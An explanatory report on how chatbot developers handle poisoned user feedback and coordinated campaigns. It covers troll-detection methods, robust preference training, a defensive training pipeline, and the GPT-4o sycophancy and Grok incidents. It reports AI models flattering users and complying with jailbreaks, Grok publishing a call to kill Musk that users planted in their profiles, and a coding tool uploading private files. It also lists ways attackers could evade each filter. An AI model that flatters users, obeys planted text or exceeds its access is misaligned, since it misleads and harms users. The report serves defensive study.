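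The team therefore used the predictions only to help rank candidates. The model writes several replies to the same message. The team ranks them using the reward model and the predicted reactions, then trains on the best one if its score is high enough. This limits the damage a bad signal can do, because every candidate is something the model already writes. If the developer keeps the best of ten replies to every message, no reply can be more than ten times as common among the winners as in the model's ordinary output. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and keeps pushing toward whatever scores highest. Ranking is safer, but a tenfold increase in each of several rounds would still compound into a very large change.

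Meta was also trying to increase engagement, meaning how many people chatted with the characters and how much. An engaging reply can be false, so the agreement between thumbs ratings and Meta's reward model is weak evidence that the ratings would help a chatbot answer factual questions.

OpenAI used ratings more directly in an update to GPT-4o that it finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The update flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, blamed too much attention to short-term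 feedback.

This doesn't prove that the ratings caused the flattery, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI's account includes no test that removed only the ratings. OpenAI's explanation is still plausible because it fits what Meta found about thank-yous and good nights. Neither company blamed an organized campaign for the behavior it saw.

Users also praise answers that a developer would not want to encourage. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied feedback that people give during a conversation, such as "Great job!" or a complaint that the answer left something out. In two large public collections of chat logs, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than randomly chosen prompts. In the examples the researchers read, users tended to praise the model for answering requests it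 should have refused. In one of the collections, many of these users were trying to get around the model's safety training and praised its harmful answers to encourage more.

Liu and colleagues then used KTO to train two small models on this feedback, rewarding answers that users had praised and penalizing those they had complained about. On a benchmark of difficult questions from real users, one model's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 or 24.3, depending on which logs they used. The other's rose from −19.0 to −18.8 or 11.7. Errors by the program that searched the logs for feedback may partly explain the poor results. Checked against the researchers' labels, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

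These biases would remain even if a developer removed every troll, and they make some campaigns easier than others. A group that wants a chatbot to flatter people or comply with harmful requests will often rate answers the same way many ordinary users do, so fewer honest ratings will oppose it. For a chatbot that attracts organized hostility, the sensible default is to have staff write or check the training answers and to use raw ratings only to rank candidate answers or find faults.

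### Helpers and trolls

Some developers will train on users' judgments anyway, and they need a way to tell honest users from hostile ones. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) ran an early direct test of ways to do this in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They trained a small program to classify messages as safe or unsafe, using labels from simulated users. "Helpers" labeled everything correctly, while "trolls", who made up half of the users in the main tests, did not.

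The researchers simulated several kinds of troll. Standard trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time. "Master trolls" did the same with messages that were hard to classify, such as abuse without swear words. "Lazy trolls" often labeled at random, while others called everything safe or everything unsafe. "Gaslight trolls" supplied only subtle abuse and always labeled it safe.

To find the trolls, Ju and colleagues divided the data into parts and trained a model on all but one of them. They used this model to predict the labels in the part they had left out, then repeated the process for each part. A label that disagrees with the prediction is suspicious, but it may also be an honest label on a difficult message. A user whose labels disagree again and again is much more suspicious. One of their methods combines the two kinds of evidence:

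score = α · f + (1 − α) · g

Here f is the probability the model gives to the user's label, g is the average of that probability over the same user's other labels, and α sets how much each counts. Suppose α is 0.5 and two users each give a label with an f of 0.6. If the first user's other labels average 0.9, the first label scores 0.75. If the second user's average 0.2, the second label scores 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the developer keeps the first label and drops the second, although the model gave both the same probability.

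The table shows how often the finished classifier was wrong, averaged over safe and unsafe messages so that guessing would give 50%.

| What the researchers removed before training | Helpers only | Half standard trolls | Half gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious labels, judged one at a time | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| All labels from suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
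| All labels from the worst users, then suspicious labels from the rest | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Labels with a low combined score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| The trolls' data, identified with the answer key | 4% | 8% | 5% |

The 8% is what perfect detection would achieve, but that requires correct answers that no real developer has. The best realistic method reached 12%, still a large improvement on 31%. Removing suspicious users entirely worked less well because even standard trolls labeled a fifth of their messages correctly, and the classifier lost those too. Most of the filters also made the classifier slightly worse when there were no trolls, because they removed some honest labels.

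Every filter failed against gaslight trolls, and most did more harm than leaving the data alone. Ju and colleagues suggest this happened partly because the training data contained no correctly labeled examples of the same subtle abuse. If so, ratings on an obscure subject pose the same problem, because a filter that compares each user with the others can't detect a lie that nobody else has contradicted. If one group supplies nearly all the ratings about a small company, the filter may even flag the only honest user as the troll.

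The experiment was small and artificial. Each training set had only 200 messages, about ten per user, and real campaigns rarely make up half of all users. The researchers also examined 527 real messages sent to Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. Judging each message alongside the sender's other messages was again better at finding bad ones than judging it alone. But those users hadn't labeled anything, so this result supports looking at a person's whole record but not the method for finding false labels.

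Cai and Li test users in a way that doesn't depend on what other users think. The developer shows each user two answers, one from a strong model and one from a weaker model, without revealing which is which. The chance that a user picks the stronger model's answer is

½ + η · (μ − ½)

where μ is how often careful people prefer the stronger model and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who always judges carefully. If μ is 0.74, a careful user picks the stronger model 74% of the time and a careless one 50%. Over 50 comparisons, a careless user would do as well as a typical careful one less than once in 1,000 times.

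In a simulation with 400 users, Cai and Li ranked everyone by estimated attentiveness and dropped the bottom fifth. The trained model beat the original model 64% of the time, compared with 60% when they kept everyone. The method is good at finding careless users, but it wasn't designed for hostile ones, so someone who votes honestly on recipes and code and lies only about one politician will look attentive.

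### A training pipeline

If a developer does train on users' ratings, the following steps reduce the risk. Steps 1 to 5 are for choosing which ratings to train on, steps 6 and 7 are for checking the resulting model, and steps 8 and 9 are for limiting the harm if those checks miss something.

| Step | What it stops | What it costs | How an attacker could adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wait several weeks before using new ratings | Training on a raid before anyone has noticed it | Slower improvement | Spread the ratings over months |
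| 2. Remove near-duplicates | One prompt counting hundreds of times | Some evidence of how many people met a fault | Have a language model reword each prompt |
| 3. Cap each account and cluster | A few people supplying most of the ratings on a subject | Good ratings from the most active users | Use more accounts and make them look unrelated |
| 4. Drop votes on outputs the user dictated | Rewarding a claim that the user put into the prompt | Feedback on translation, editing and role-play | Ask leading questions |
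| 5. Relabel a sample independently | False ratings that a labeler can recognize | Labelers' time | Choose claims that are hard to check |
| 6. Train with and without the suspect batch | A harmful batch whose effect is hard to see in the ratings | At least one more training run | Keep some ratings out of the suspect batch |
| 7. Compare the models on fixed tests | Releasing a model with a measurable fault | Writing tests and keeping them secret | Target a subject that the tests leave out |
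| 8. Release in stages | Exposing every user to a new fault at once | Delay, and running two models | Make a change that most users like or never see |
| 9. Keep a rollback | A fault lasting until the next round of training | Storage, and the loss of other improvements | Repeat the campaign in the next round |

Waiting to train on feedback is useful only if someone uses the time to look for a call to action or a cluster of accounts. Urgent repairs don't have to be delayed, because staff can correct a dangerous answer without using user ratings.

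Nie and colleagues remove near-duplicates (step 2) by converting each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then discarding prompts whose numbers are very close. They did this for variety, but it would also weaken a campaign that uses one template. Since the number of false ratings matters more than their share, reducing 200 to 20 could be enough to make the campaign fail. The developer should still record how many copies it removed, because 200 people may have met the same real fault.

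The cap in step 3 has to be a fixed number, not a percentage. Meta limits each character to 3% of the conversations it selects, which keeps popular characters from dominating the training. But in *LLM Hypnosis*, 100 false ratings changed a model's choice of financial news and made up 1% of the data, so a 3% cap would have let them all through. If each account could contribute two ratings on any one subject, a group would need 50 accounts to supply 100 ratings, and would have to keep the developer from recognizing those accounts as a cluster.

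Step 4 targets that attack's random-choice prompts, which contained the false claim. The developer can check automatically whether most of a rated reply already appears in the prompt. An attacker who can't dictate the claim has to wait for the model to make it unprompted. If that happens in 1% of replies, collecting 100 upvotes takes 10,000 prompts, compared with about 200 when the model chooses at random. Leading questions would raise that rate, so step 4 makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

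Dropping the vote may not be enough if the conversation stays in the training data. Nie and colleagues tried to reduce their model's use of emojis by hiding them from the reward model. The average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps, because the conversations the model was learning to continue were full of them. A platform chatbot might learn hostility from hostile threads in the same way, although Nie and colleagues did not test this. A developer who rejects a baited reply should also remove the thread from the training prompts.

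In step 5, the labelers shouldn't see how the user voted, and a purely random sample isn't enough. Suppose 10,000 ratings include 120 about one company, of which 100 are false. A random sample of 300 would contain about three of the false ones. If honest users are wrong a fifth of the time, those three would be hard to notice among about 60 honest mistakes. If the developer samples 20 of the 120 ratings about that company, about 17 will be false, and the labelers are very likely to notice.

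Several people should label each item. Nie and colleagues had three annotators compare the same pairs of replies, then tested reward models before and after training. Measured against one randomly chosen annotator, accuracy seemed to barely change, from 59.0% before training to between 58.9% and 60.2% after. On the pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to about 71%. Labels from single annotators were good enough to train on but too noisy to show that the training had worked. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable each annotator is from their disagreements with others, which also requires several labels per comparison.

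Step 6 is an ablation like the one a developer can run on a system prompt. The suspect batch might be all the ratings from one cluster, or everything that arrived during a burst. Suppose the model endorses a false claim in 52% of tests after training on all the data, but in only 6% after training without the suspect batch. The developer should then put the suspect batch back, leave out an ordinary batch of the same size, and train again. If the rate is still about 50%, the drop to 6% came from removing the suspect batch rather than from training on less data.

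Comparing models trained with and without the suspect batch shows what the batch changed, but someone who knows the right answer has to judge whether the change was bad. If the batch came from a patients' association, removing it might make the chatbot give the wrong painkiller dose again. The comparison also fails if half of the campaign's ratings are outside the suspect batch, because both models will have learned from them.

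The fixed tests (step 7) have to cover the same subjects as the ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, the model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed while it was learning falsehoods. OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, and the April update's results on the other tests generally looked good. The tests also have to be separate from the training data, or the developer will measure how well the model has learned the test.

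Disagreement between two measures can be a warning sign. Before releasing the 12th version of its model, Meta compared it with the previous one using two reward models. The new version won 70.7% of comparisons under the reward model based on public users' conversations, but only 43.7% under the one based on internal conversations. After release, people who used the new version engaged with it 2.9% less. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard on a flawed score, and they now treat win rates above 65% as suspicious. That threshold comes from one product, so other developers would have to find their own.

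For step 8, Meta typically gives 10% of its traffic to the new model and 10% to the old one for a week. OpenAI ran a similar test before releasing the flattering update, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results. A staged release can't catch a fault that users enjoy if the developer measures only their approval. It can also miss a fault on an obscure subject. If one conversation in 100,000 is about the company a group has targeted, a test with a million conversations will include only about ten.

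Going back to an earlier model (step 9) can take about a day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong, and that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. A developer who restores the old model also has to remove the bad ratings from the pool, or the next round of training will bring the fault back.

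None of these studies tested all nine steps together. The steps against duplicates, dictated outputs and overactive accounts take little effort and should stop a crude campaign. A patient group that uses many believable accounts to reward a claim labelers can't check could get past most of the steps.

### What robust training methods guarantee

Researchers have also tried to design training methods that provably limit an attacker's influence without identifying the attacker. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) do this for DPO in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They assume the attacker can reverse up to K of the votes on which answer in a pair is better.

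They assume a simple kind of model, in which the logarithm of an answer's probability is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a constant for each prompt. In such a model, reversing a vote changes the gradient (the direction and size of the adjustment that training makes) by an amount that doesn't depend on the model's current state. Its size is

s = β · ‖v‖

where v is the difference between the features of the two answers, ‖v‖ is its length, and β is a constant of the training method. The developer can therefore calculate before training how much damage each reversed vote could do. The method removes the K pairs with the largest s, whether or not anyone has tampered with them, and trains on the rest.

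The guarantee is that whichever K or fewer votes the attacker reverses, the gradient differs from the one that complete and honest data would give by at most

B + K · δ / (N − K)

N is the number of pairs, δ is the largest s among those that remain, and B is the error caused by removing pairs.

This guarantee does cover colluding users, because it makes no difference whether one person reverses 300 votes or 300 people reverse one each. But the developer must know an upper limit on the number of reversed votes, and the guarantee fails if the real number is higher. To extend it from the gradient to the finished model, Yang and colleagues also assume that training never moves the parameters beyond a fixed distance from where they started. The proof applies to a simpler kind of model than real language models. It also covers only reversed votes on pairs that are already in the data, so it does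 not cover organized users who write their own prompts and vote on the answers, as in *LLM Hypnosis*.

Even where it applies, the guarantee may offer little. Suppose there are 10,000 pairs, K is 100, each of the 100 removed pairs has an s of 1.5, and δ is 1.2. The second term is then about 0.012, while with no defense, reversing the 100 most damaging votes would change the gradient by at most 100 × 1.5 / 10,000, or 0.015. B can cancel this small improvement. Yang and colleagues' general formula for the largest possible B gives 0.027 here, and with that formula the guaranteed limit is never better than the limit for ordinary DPO. The method helps in the worst case only if the removed pairs resemble the others closely enough to keep B small.

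In their experiments, the defense worked better when the attack suited it. They reversed 30% of 160,000 votes and measured how far the trained model was from one trained on honest data, where 0 means no difference. When the attacker reversed the votes with the largest s, removing those votes cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attacker with a specific target, the method needed an added penalty for moving far from the starting model. The distance was then 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone. With fewer reversed votes, the defense sometimes did more harm than the attack.

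A different line of work tries to remove the incentive to lie. A training method is strategyproof if nobody can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single dishonest labeler can almost completely ruin the result of an existing method that maximizes average satisfaction, by exaggerating a preference about something the other labelers don't care about. The paper also proved that, in the worst case, any fully strategyproof method with k labelers produces a model k times worse than the best possible one.

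One compromise is to estimate each labeler's preferences separately and take the median for each feature. Suppose five people want replies of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 200 words. The median is 70 and the average is 92. If the last person claims to want 2,000 words, the average jumps to 452 but the median stays at 70. The method is only approximately strategyproof because the developer has to estimate preferences from a limited number of votes. The possible gain from lying shrinks as each person rates more comparisons.

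This guarantee covers one labeler at a time, whatever the others report, but it doesn't limit what a group can gain by lying together. If 30 of 100 labelers all claim to want extremely long replies, the median moves from the middle of the honest answers to a length greater than about 70% of the honest labelers want. If 51 do, they decide the result. Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that the developer chooses which comparisons each person rates, and that those comparisons cover the full range of what the model might do. Users of a public chatbot choose their own prompts, so neither assumption holds for ordinary thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A developer could come closer to meeting them by asking randomly chosen users to rate answers to prompts that staff have selected.

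Other recent results cover groups but only weakly limit the damage they can do. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026), the total loss from an attack can grow in proportion to the number of reversed votes. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) covers an attacker who can alter a share ε of the data in any way. Earlier methods for a single model limit the loss to an amount proportional to √ε, so reducing the attacker's share a hundredfold lowers the limit only tenfold. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recommends voting rules that are harder to manipulate than averaging, along with questions that ask people for more than a choice between two answers.

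Most of these guarantees concern overall performance, while a campaign may target only one subject. If a group changes the model's answer to one question in 100,000, average performance hardly changes, so the guarantee can hold even though the group got what it wanted.

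## Deciding what to change and explaining it

After replaying a reported failure, sampling ordinary replies and looking for signs of coordination, a developer has reason to change the model only if the failure is genuine. Coordination matters for other decisions, such as how far to trust the number of complaints and which ratings to keep out of training.

| Failure | Reaction | Example | The model | Other action |
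|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Organized | A patients' association reports a wrong painkiller dose | Fix the fault | Estimate how common the fault is from a random sample, not from the campaign's reports |
| Genuine | Spontaneous | A faulty update makes the chatbot insult people across the platform | Withdraw the update, then look for the cause | Treat the number of independent reports as a rough sign of how far the fault has spread |
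| Manufactured | Organized | A forum's members report a correct answer about who won an election | Leave it alone | Keep the group's ratings out of training, and act against accounts that knowingly file false reports |
| Manufactured | Spontaneous | One person fakes a screenshot and strangers believe it | Leave it alone | Publish the real reply with its thread, and don't punish people for believing the fake |

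Some incidents belong in two rows. Users planted a call to kill Musk in their profiles, and Grok published it. The story that Grok had turned on its owner was manufactured, but publishing the call was a real failure. The developer has to deal with each separately.

Other complaints don't belong in the table because they are sincere objections to an output that the policy allows. If the developer decides that the objectors are right and changes the policy, it should write down the new rule and apply it to similar outputs, including ones nobody has complained about.

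### Quick steps and lasting ones

A developer often has to act before it knows how to classify an incident. It can use weak evidence to justify steps that are easy to undo, and wait for better evidence before making lasting changes.

| Step | What it affects | How to undo it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide or delete a reply | One post | Restore the saved copy | One credible report if the failure is severe; otherwise a look at the logs |
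| Filter a narrow kind of output | Replies that match the filter | Switch it off | Several confirmed examples, and a count of the harmless replies it blocks |
| Pause posting | Everyone who uses the public account | Resume | Severe failures that are still happening and that a filter can't stop |
| Edit the system prompt | Replies on every subject | Restore the old text, if someone notices the side effects | Replays that identify the cause, and tests of the new prompt on unrelated questions |
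| Retrain | The model, and perhaps its successors | Restore an earlier model and lose other improvements | A failure that persists under different prompts, its rate in ordinary use, and training examples that staff have checked |

xAI took several quick steps on 8 July 2025, the day of Grok's antisemitic posts. It deleted posts and, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), said it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". PinkNews' *Musk’s AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts* (2025) reports that the company also restricted Grok to answering X users with images. None of this required xAI to know why Grok had failed.

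Quick steps still have drawbacks. Suppose a filter catches 95% of failures and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless replies (both rates are invented). Among a million replies with 900 failures, it would block 855 failures and about 5,000 harmless replies, including some that quoted hate speech to condemn it. That may be acceptable for a day but not for a year, so each emergency filter should have an expiry date. Staff should also save a copy of every post they delete, because they will need it as evidence for a replay.

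A prompt edit takes effect at once, but it affects answers on every subject and stays in force until somebody has a reason to review it. Restoring an older prompt that staff have already tested is a reasonable emergency measure, while writing a new one in a hurry is much riskier. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, observe that developers rarely report systematic evaluations of their system prompts and appear to edit them ad hoc.

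### From a complaint to an instruction

In June 2025, a dispute over one of Grok's answers preceded a series of changes to the instructions that shape all its answers. On 17 June, a user asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Says He's Working to 'Fix' Grok After AI Disagrees With Him* (2025), Grok answered that the data suggested right-wing violence had been "more frequent and deadly", and added that biased reporting might skew perceptions and that definitions of political violence varied.

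According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, a user complained that Grok was too progressive. Musk agreed, calling Grok's answer "objectively false", accusing it of "parroting legacy media" and writing, "Working on it."

Staff could have checked whether this answer was a failure. Grok later cited studies that it said counted 267 right-wing incidents with 91 deaths and 66 left-wing incidents with 19 deaths. A chatbot's own figures need checking, but The Decoder notes that multiple studies support the claim that right-wing violence tends to be deadlier. If staff had found that Grok misreported the studies, or that better ones disagreed, they could have corrected that answer. Musk's post, as Gizmodo quotes it, offered no evidence.

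Axios' *Musk's thumb on history's scale* (2025) reports that on 21 June Musk announced a far larger remedy, in which xAI would use a new version of Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain on the result. The same day he asked X users for "divisive facts" to train Grok on, by which he meant claims that were politically incorrect but true. Czopek found many false statements among the replies, including that second-hand smoke doesn't exist, that Michelle Obama is a man, and that COVID-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths. According to Axios, people also sent in Holocaust denial.

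This was a poor way to collect training data. The call attracted people who believed such claims and gave everyone else little reason to take part. With many people on one side and hardly any on the other, a few false ratings can change a model. Staff could have discarded the false replies, and neither Czopek nor Axios reports that xAI trained on any of them.

The changes to Grok's public instructions came in July.

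| Date in July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|
| 6 | xAI tells Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that are "well substantiated", and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased |
| 8 | xAI removes the instruction about politically incorrect claims but keeps the one about the media |
| 11–12 | xAI tells Grok not to trust the mainstream media blindly, and adds a milder permission to be politically incorrect |
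| 15 | xAI brings back an earlier prompt that allows politically incorrect answers, and tells Grok to form its own views rather than adopt Musk's |

NPR dates the removal to Tuesday 8 July, while Neumann and colleagues found it under 9 July in xAI's public record of edits, perhaps because time zones differ. The removal was incomplete. eWeek noted that the instruction about the media remained. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) found that the prompt for Grok 4, which xAI launched that week, allowed politically incorrect statements after the company had withdrawn that permission from Grok 3. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* quotes the original wording from Grok 4's prompt in mid-July.

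When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning". The new answer was "low fertility rates", a concern of Musk's, according to Texas Public Radio (2025).

These accounts show an owner amplifying complaints, but they don't prove that an organized campaign changed Grok. Nobody has shown that the people who objected to the answer about violence knew one another or followed a plan. The people who sent in "divisive facts" did respond to a shared call, but it came from Musk himself. The link between the June complaint and the July instructions is also inferred from their timing and content. It is plausible, since Musk had promised a fix and the new instructions told Grok to distrust the media he had blamed. But Quiroz-Gutierrez noted in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward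 tilt* (2025) that it was unclear at the time whether Musk was driving the changes.

The case is a warning to developers that an organized group may not need thousands of accounts. If one person can order a change to the prompt, the group only needs to get that person's attention. The weights, caps and random panels that protect a queue of reports don't stop a complaint that goes directly to the owner.

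### The case for correcting Grok

xAI's stated aim is a politically neutral chatbot that seeks the truth, and there is nothing improper about editing a prompt to achieve it. The company had some reason to suspect a bias. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, cite a number of studies in which language models tended toward left-leaning views on social issues and often toward libertarian ones on economics. A developer who found such a lean in its own model could reasonably try to remove it.

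The July instruction also included a safeguard, allowing politically incorrect claims only if they were well substantiated. xAI sometimes acted against its owner's apparent interest. According to The Decoder, after users noticed that Grok 4 was searching for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions, the company wrote that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promised to fix the underlying model.

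But an edit intended to make a chatbot neutral may not make it so. Under the 6 July prompt, Grok reversed its June answer to the question about political violence and associated the left with more violent incidents, even though the prompt required good evidence. To find out whether an edit makes a chatbot more neutral, someone has to measure its answers before and after.

### The New York Times test

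The New York Times went back and tested earlier versions of Grok. Its reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, to Grok through xAI's programming interface. The Decoder explains that they recreated earlier versions of the public chatbot by supplying the system prompts xAI had used at different times.

By 11 July, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a Times passage quoted by FlowingData, a statistics blog. Heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the first update after the antisemitic posts moved the answers significantly to the left, and that xAI reversed this within days. Grok's answer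 on the number of genders changed from potentially infinite on 8 July to only two on 11 July.

An average would have hidden most of this. Suppose that 21 answers moved one point to the right on some scale, 14 moved one point to the left and 6 stayed where they were. The average shift is

(21 − 14) / 41 ≈ 0.17 points to the right

although 35 of the 41 answers changed by a full point. A developer who checked only the average might conclude that the edit had done very little. The count is also weak evidence of an overall move to the right. If each of the 35 answers had been equally likely to move either way, at least 21 would have moved right about 16% of the time. The split between economic and social questions is more informative, because it suggests that a general instruction had different effects on different subjects.

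The Times also tested a business version of Grok that runs without xAI's public instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the public Grok's slant came from deliberate editorial choices. The comparison is good evidence that the prompt caused the slant, but someone who believes ChatGPT and Gemini lean left won't accept their answers as a neutral baseline, and could conclude that the prompt corrected a bias. A survey of opinions can't settle this, though checking factual answers against good sources sometimes can.

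Recreating a prompt doesn't fully recreate the live chatbot either. When the Times ran the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say which side had been more violent without "neutral statistics". If that prompt was still in use on 17 June, the live chatbot gave a different answer under the same instructions. The difference could be due to chance, or to posts in the thread or in Grok's search results.

### Testing an edit before it goes live

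A developer can run the same kind of test before an edit reaches the public, when it can still discard the edit:

1. Choose the questions before writing the edit, and include many that have nothing to do with the complaint.
2. Run the old and new prompts on the same version of the model, many times per question.
3. Have graders score the answers without knowing which prompt produced them.
4. Compare the scores subject by subject, and check factual answers against sources.
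5. Repeat the test inside real threads, including hostile ones, with search switched on.
6. Discard the edit if it causes larger side effects than the developer agreed to accept in advance.

If xAI had run this comparison on the instruction of 6 July, it could have seen answers on taxes and abortion move in opposite directions before any user did. Asking 41 questions 50 times under each of two prompts would take only 4,100 answers. Agreeing on how much change is acceptable would be harder, because a developer who wants to shift its model's politics will see some of the side effects as the purpose of the edit.

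The test has to include all of the live model's input, not just the prompt file. xAI said it already tested Grok's specialized prompt against the kinds of people who use X before releasing changes. The 8 July failure still got through, after an update to other code added old instructions to Grok's input that a test of the prompt file alone would have missed.

Outsiders can detect some edits to a chatbot's system prompt without seeing it. Kröger and Barkett adapted a statistical test that compares two batches of answers to the same questions. A program converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages each batch, and measures how similar the averages are. It then repeatedly shuffles the answers to each question between the batches. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the averages are at least as different as the original averages. In an experiment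 with Grok 4's real system prompt, the test detected all 37 altered prompts and raised no false alarms on 13 unaltered ones. The researchers made the alterations themselves, so the method may do worse on edits that someone has tried to conceal. At their p-value threshold of 0.05, someone who tested an unchanged chatbot every week would get two or three false alarms a year.

The test can show that answers changed, but not whether they improved or why the developer changed them. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) had a similar limit. It found that Grok's answers about abortion differed between Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July, and that the newer release was more willing to answer conservatives. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended this or caused it accidentally through other training decisions.

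### When users are right

Ignoring public reaction altogether would also be a mistake, because users sometimes find faults that staff have introduced. A developer may be tempted to do so after users have baited its chatbot and mobilized its owner over a correct answer.

In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and found, in the reasoning it displayed, an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the instruction was real. According to Nolan (2025), *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Babuschkin said that an employee had added it without asking for approval, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI had reverted it as soon as people pointed it out.

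Some of those users may well have disliked Musk, but that didn't affect whether they were right. Anyone could read the instruction, so a single report was enough to justify removing it. xAI didn't need to estimate how many people objected or find out whether they knew one another. Babuschkin cited the episode as proof that keeping the prompts open worked.

Another complaint that outsiders could check concerned Grok Build, a programming tool from xAI. Users protested in July 2026 after discovering that it could upload the whole directory they ran it in to the company's storage. Willison (2026) quotes a user who had seen it upload passwords and private documents. xAI switched off the uploads, promised to delete the data and published the tool's code. No one has shown that users organized the protest in any elaborate way, and the uploads would have been real even if they had.

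These two faults were easier to settle than most complaints about a chatbot's answers because people could point to a line of text or a transferred file. They also suggest a practical advantage of letting users inspect a chatbot's instructions. Users can then report the cause of a failure as well as the output, and a developer can verify a cause much faster than it can judge a disputed answer.

### The incentive to blame users

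Developers benefit from calling a failure manufactured. If users caused it, the company doesn't have to retrain the model, admit that its tests were inadequate or, perhaps, pay damages. Microsoft called the attack on Tay coordinated, and in November 2025 Musk attributed Grok's praise of him to "adversarial prompting", although neutral questions had produced it too.

xAI's statement about the July failure contains a smaller example. *groks instructies*, a Dutch web page, reproduces the full text. The company says that it disabled Grok on X at 3:13 PM Pacific time "due to increased abusive usage". Yet the same statement traces the failure to xAI's own update and says that the outdated code was live for 16 hours, a period that ended at about the time of the shutdown. Abuse may well have increased as people discovered what Grok would say, but by xAI's own account it was exploiting a fault that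 the company had introduced.

How much an outsider should believe a developer depends on whether it would have made the same claim about a genuine failure. Let m be the chance, before the developer comments, that the failure was manufactured, and let d be the chance that the developer would call a genuine failure manufactured. If it always says so when the claim is true, the chance that the claim is true becomes

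m / (m + d(1 − m))

Suppose m is 30%. The claim raises the chance to about 90% if d is 5%, but only to 46% if d is 50%. If the developer blames users every time, the chance stays at 30%. A developer who wants to be believed when a campaign really has happened therefore has a reason to admit genuine failures, and to publish evidence that it could not produce if the claim were false.

A company facing an outcry may also apologize for a correct answer because apologizing ends the story sooner. Blaming an employee can be convenient too. Babuschkin blamed the February edit on someone from OpenAI who had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, but that didn't explain why one person could change the public prompt without review. After another unauthorized edit in May made Grok bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, xAI promised to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review.

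### What an outsider needs

To check a claim that users manufactured a failure, an outsider would need four kinds of evidence:

- **Replay results.** The original thread and the number of failures with and without the provocation, so that others can see whether the chatbot also failed on neutral questions.
- **Failure rates.** The share of a random sample of ordinary replies that failed, before and during the incident, with the sample size and the definition of failure.
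- **The prompt's change history.** Every instruction the model received, including text that other code added, with the time of each change.
- **Evidence of coordination.** The call to action, or the timing and shared behavior of the accounts, and an estimate of how often the same method flags strangers.

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some of this. Threads can contain personal information, and describing in detail how a company detects coordinated accounts would help the next group avoid detection. Neumann and colleagues acknowledge that keeping prompts secret can protect a company's methods and make attacks harder. A developer can let an independent examiner inspect sensitive records and publish the totals. Failure rates and the text of a withdrawn instruction will seldom need to be kept secret.

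Measured against this list, the public explanations for Tay and Grok are thin.

| Explanation | Replay results | Failure rates | Change history | Evidence of coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2016: a coordinated attack on Tay | None | None | None | None from Microsoft; outsiders found instructions on 4chan |
| xAI, February 2025: an employee's unapproved edit | None | None | xAI confirmed the instruction that users had found | Not claimed |
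| xAI, May 2025: an unauthorized edit | None | None | The time of the edit; xAI published its prompts afterward | Not claimed |
| xAI, July 2025: outdated instructions | Tests described, without figures | None | The text and time of the change | None for the "abusive usage" |
| Musk, November 2025: adversarial prompting | None | None | A public prompt with no line that clearly explained the praise | None |

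The explanations that admitted a mistake gave outsiders more to check than the ones that blamed users. For instance, The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI dated the edit to the early hours of 14 May and said it had restored the previous prompt. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and a company that has found a faulty instruction has more to publish than one that is still guessing.

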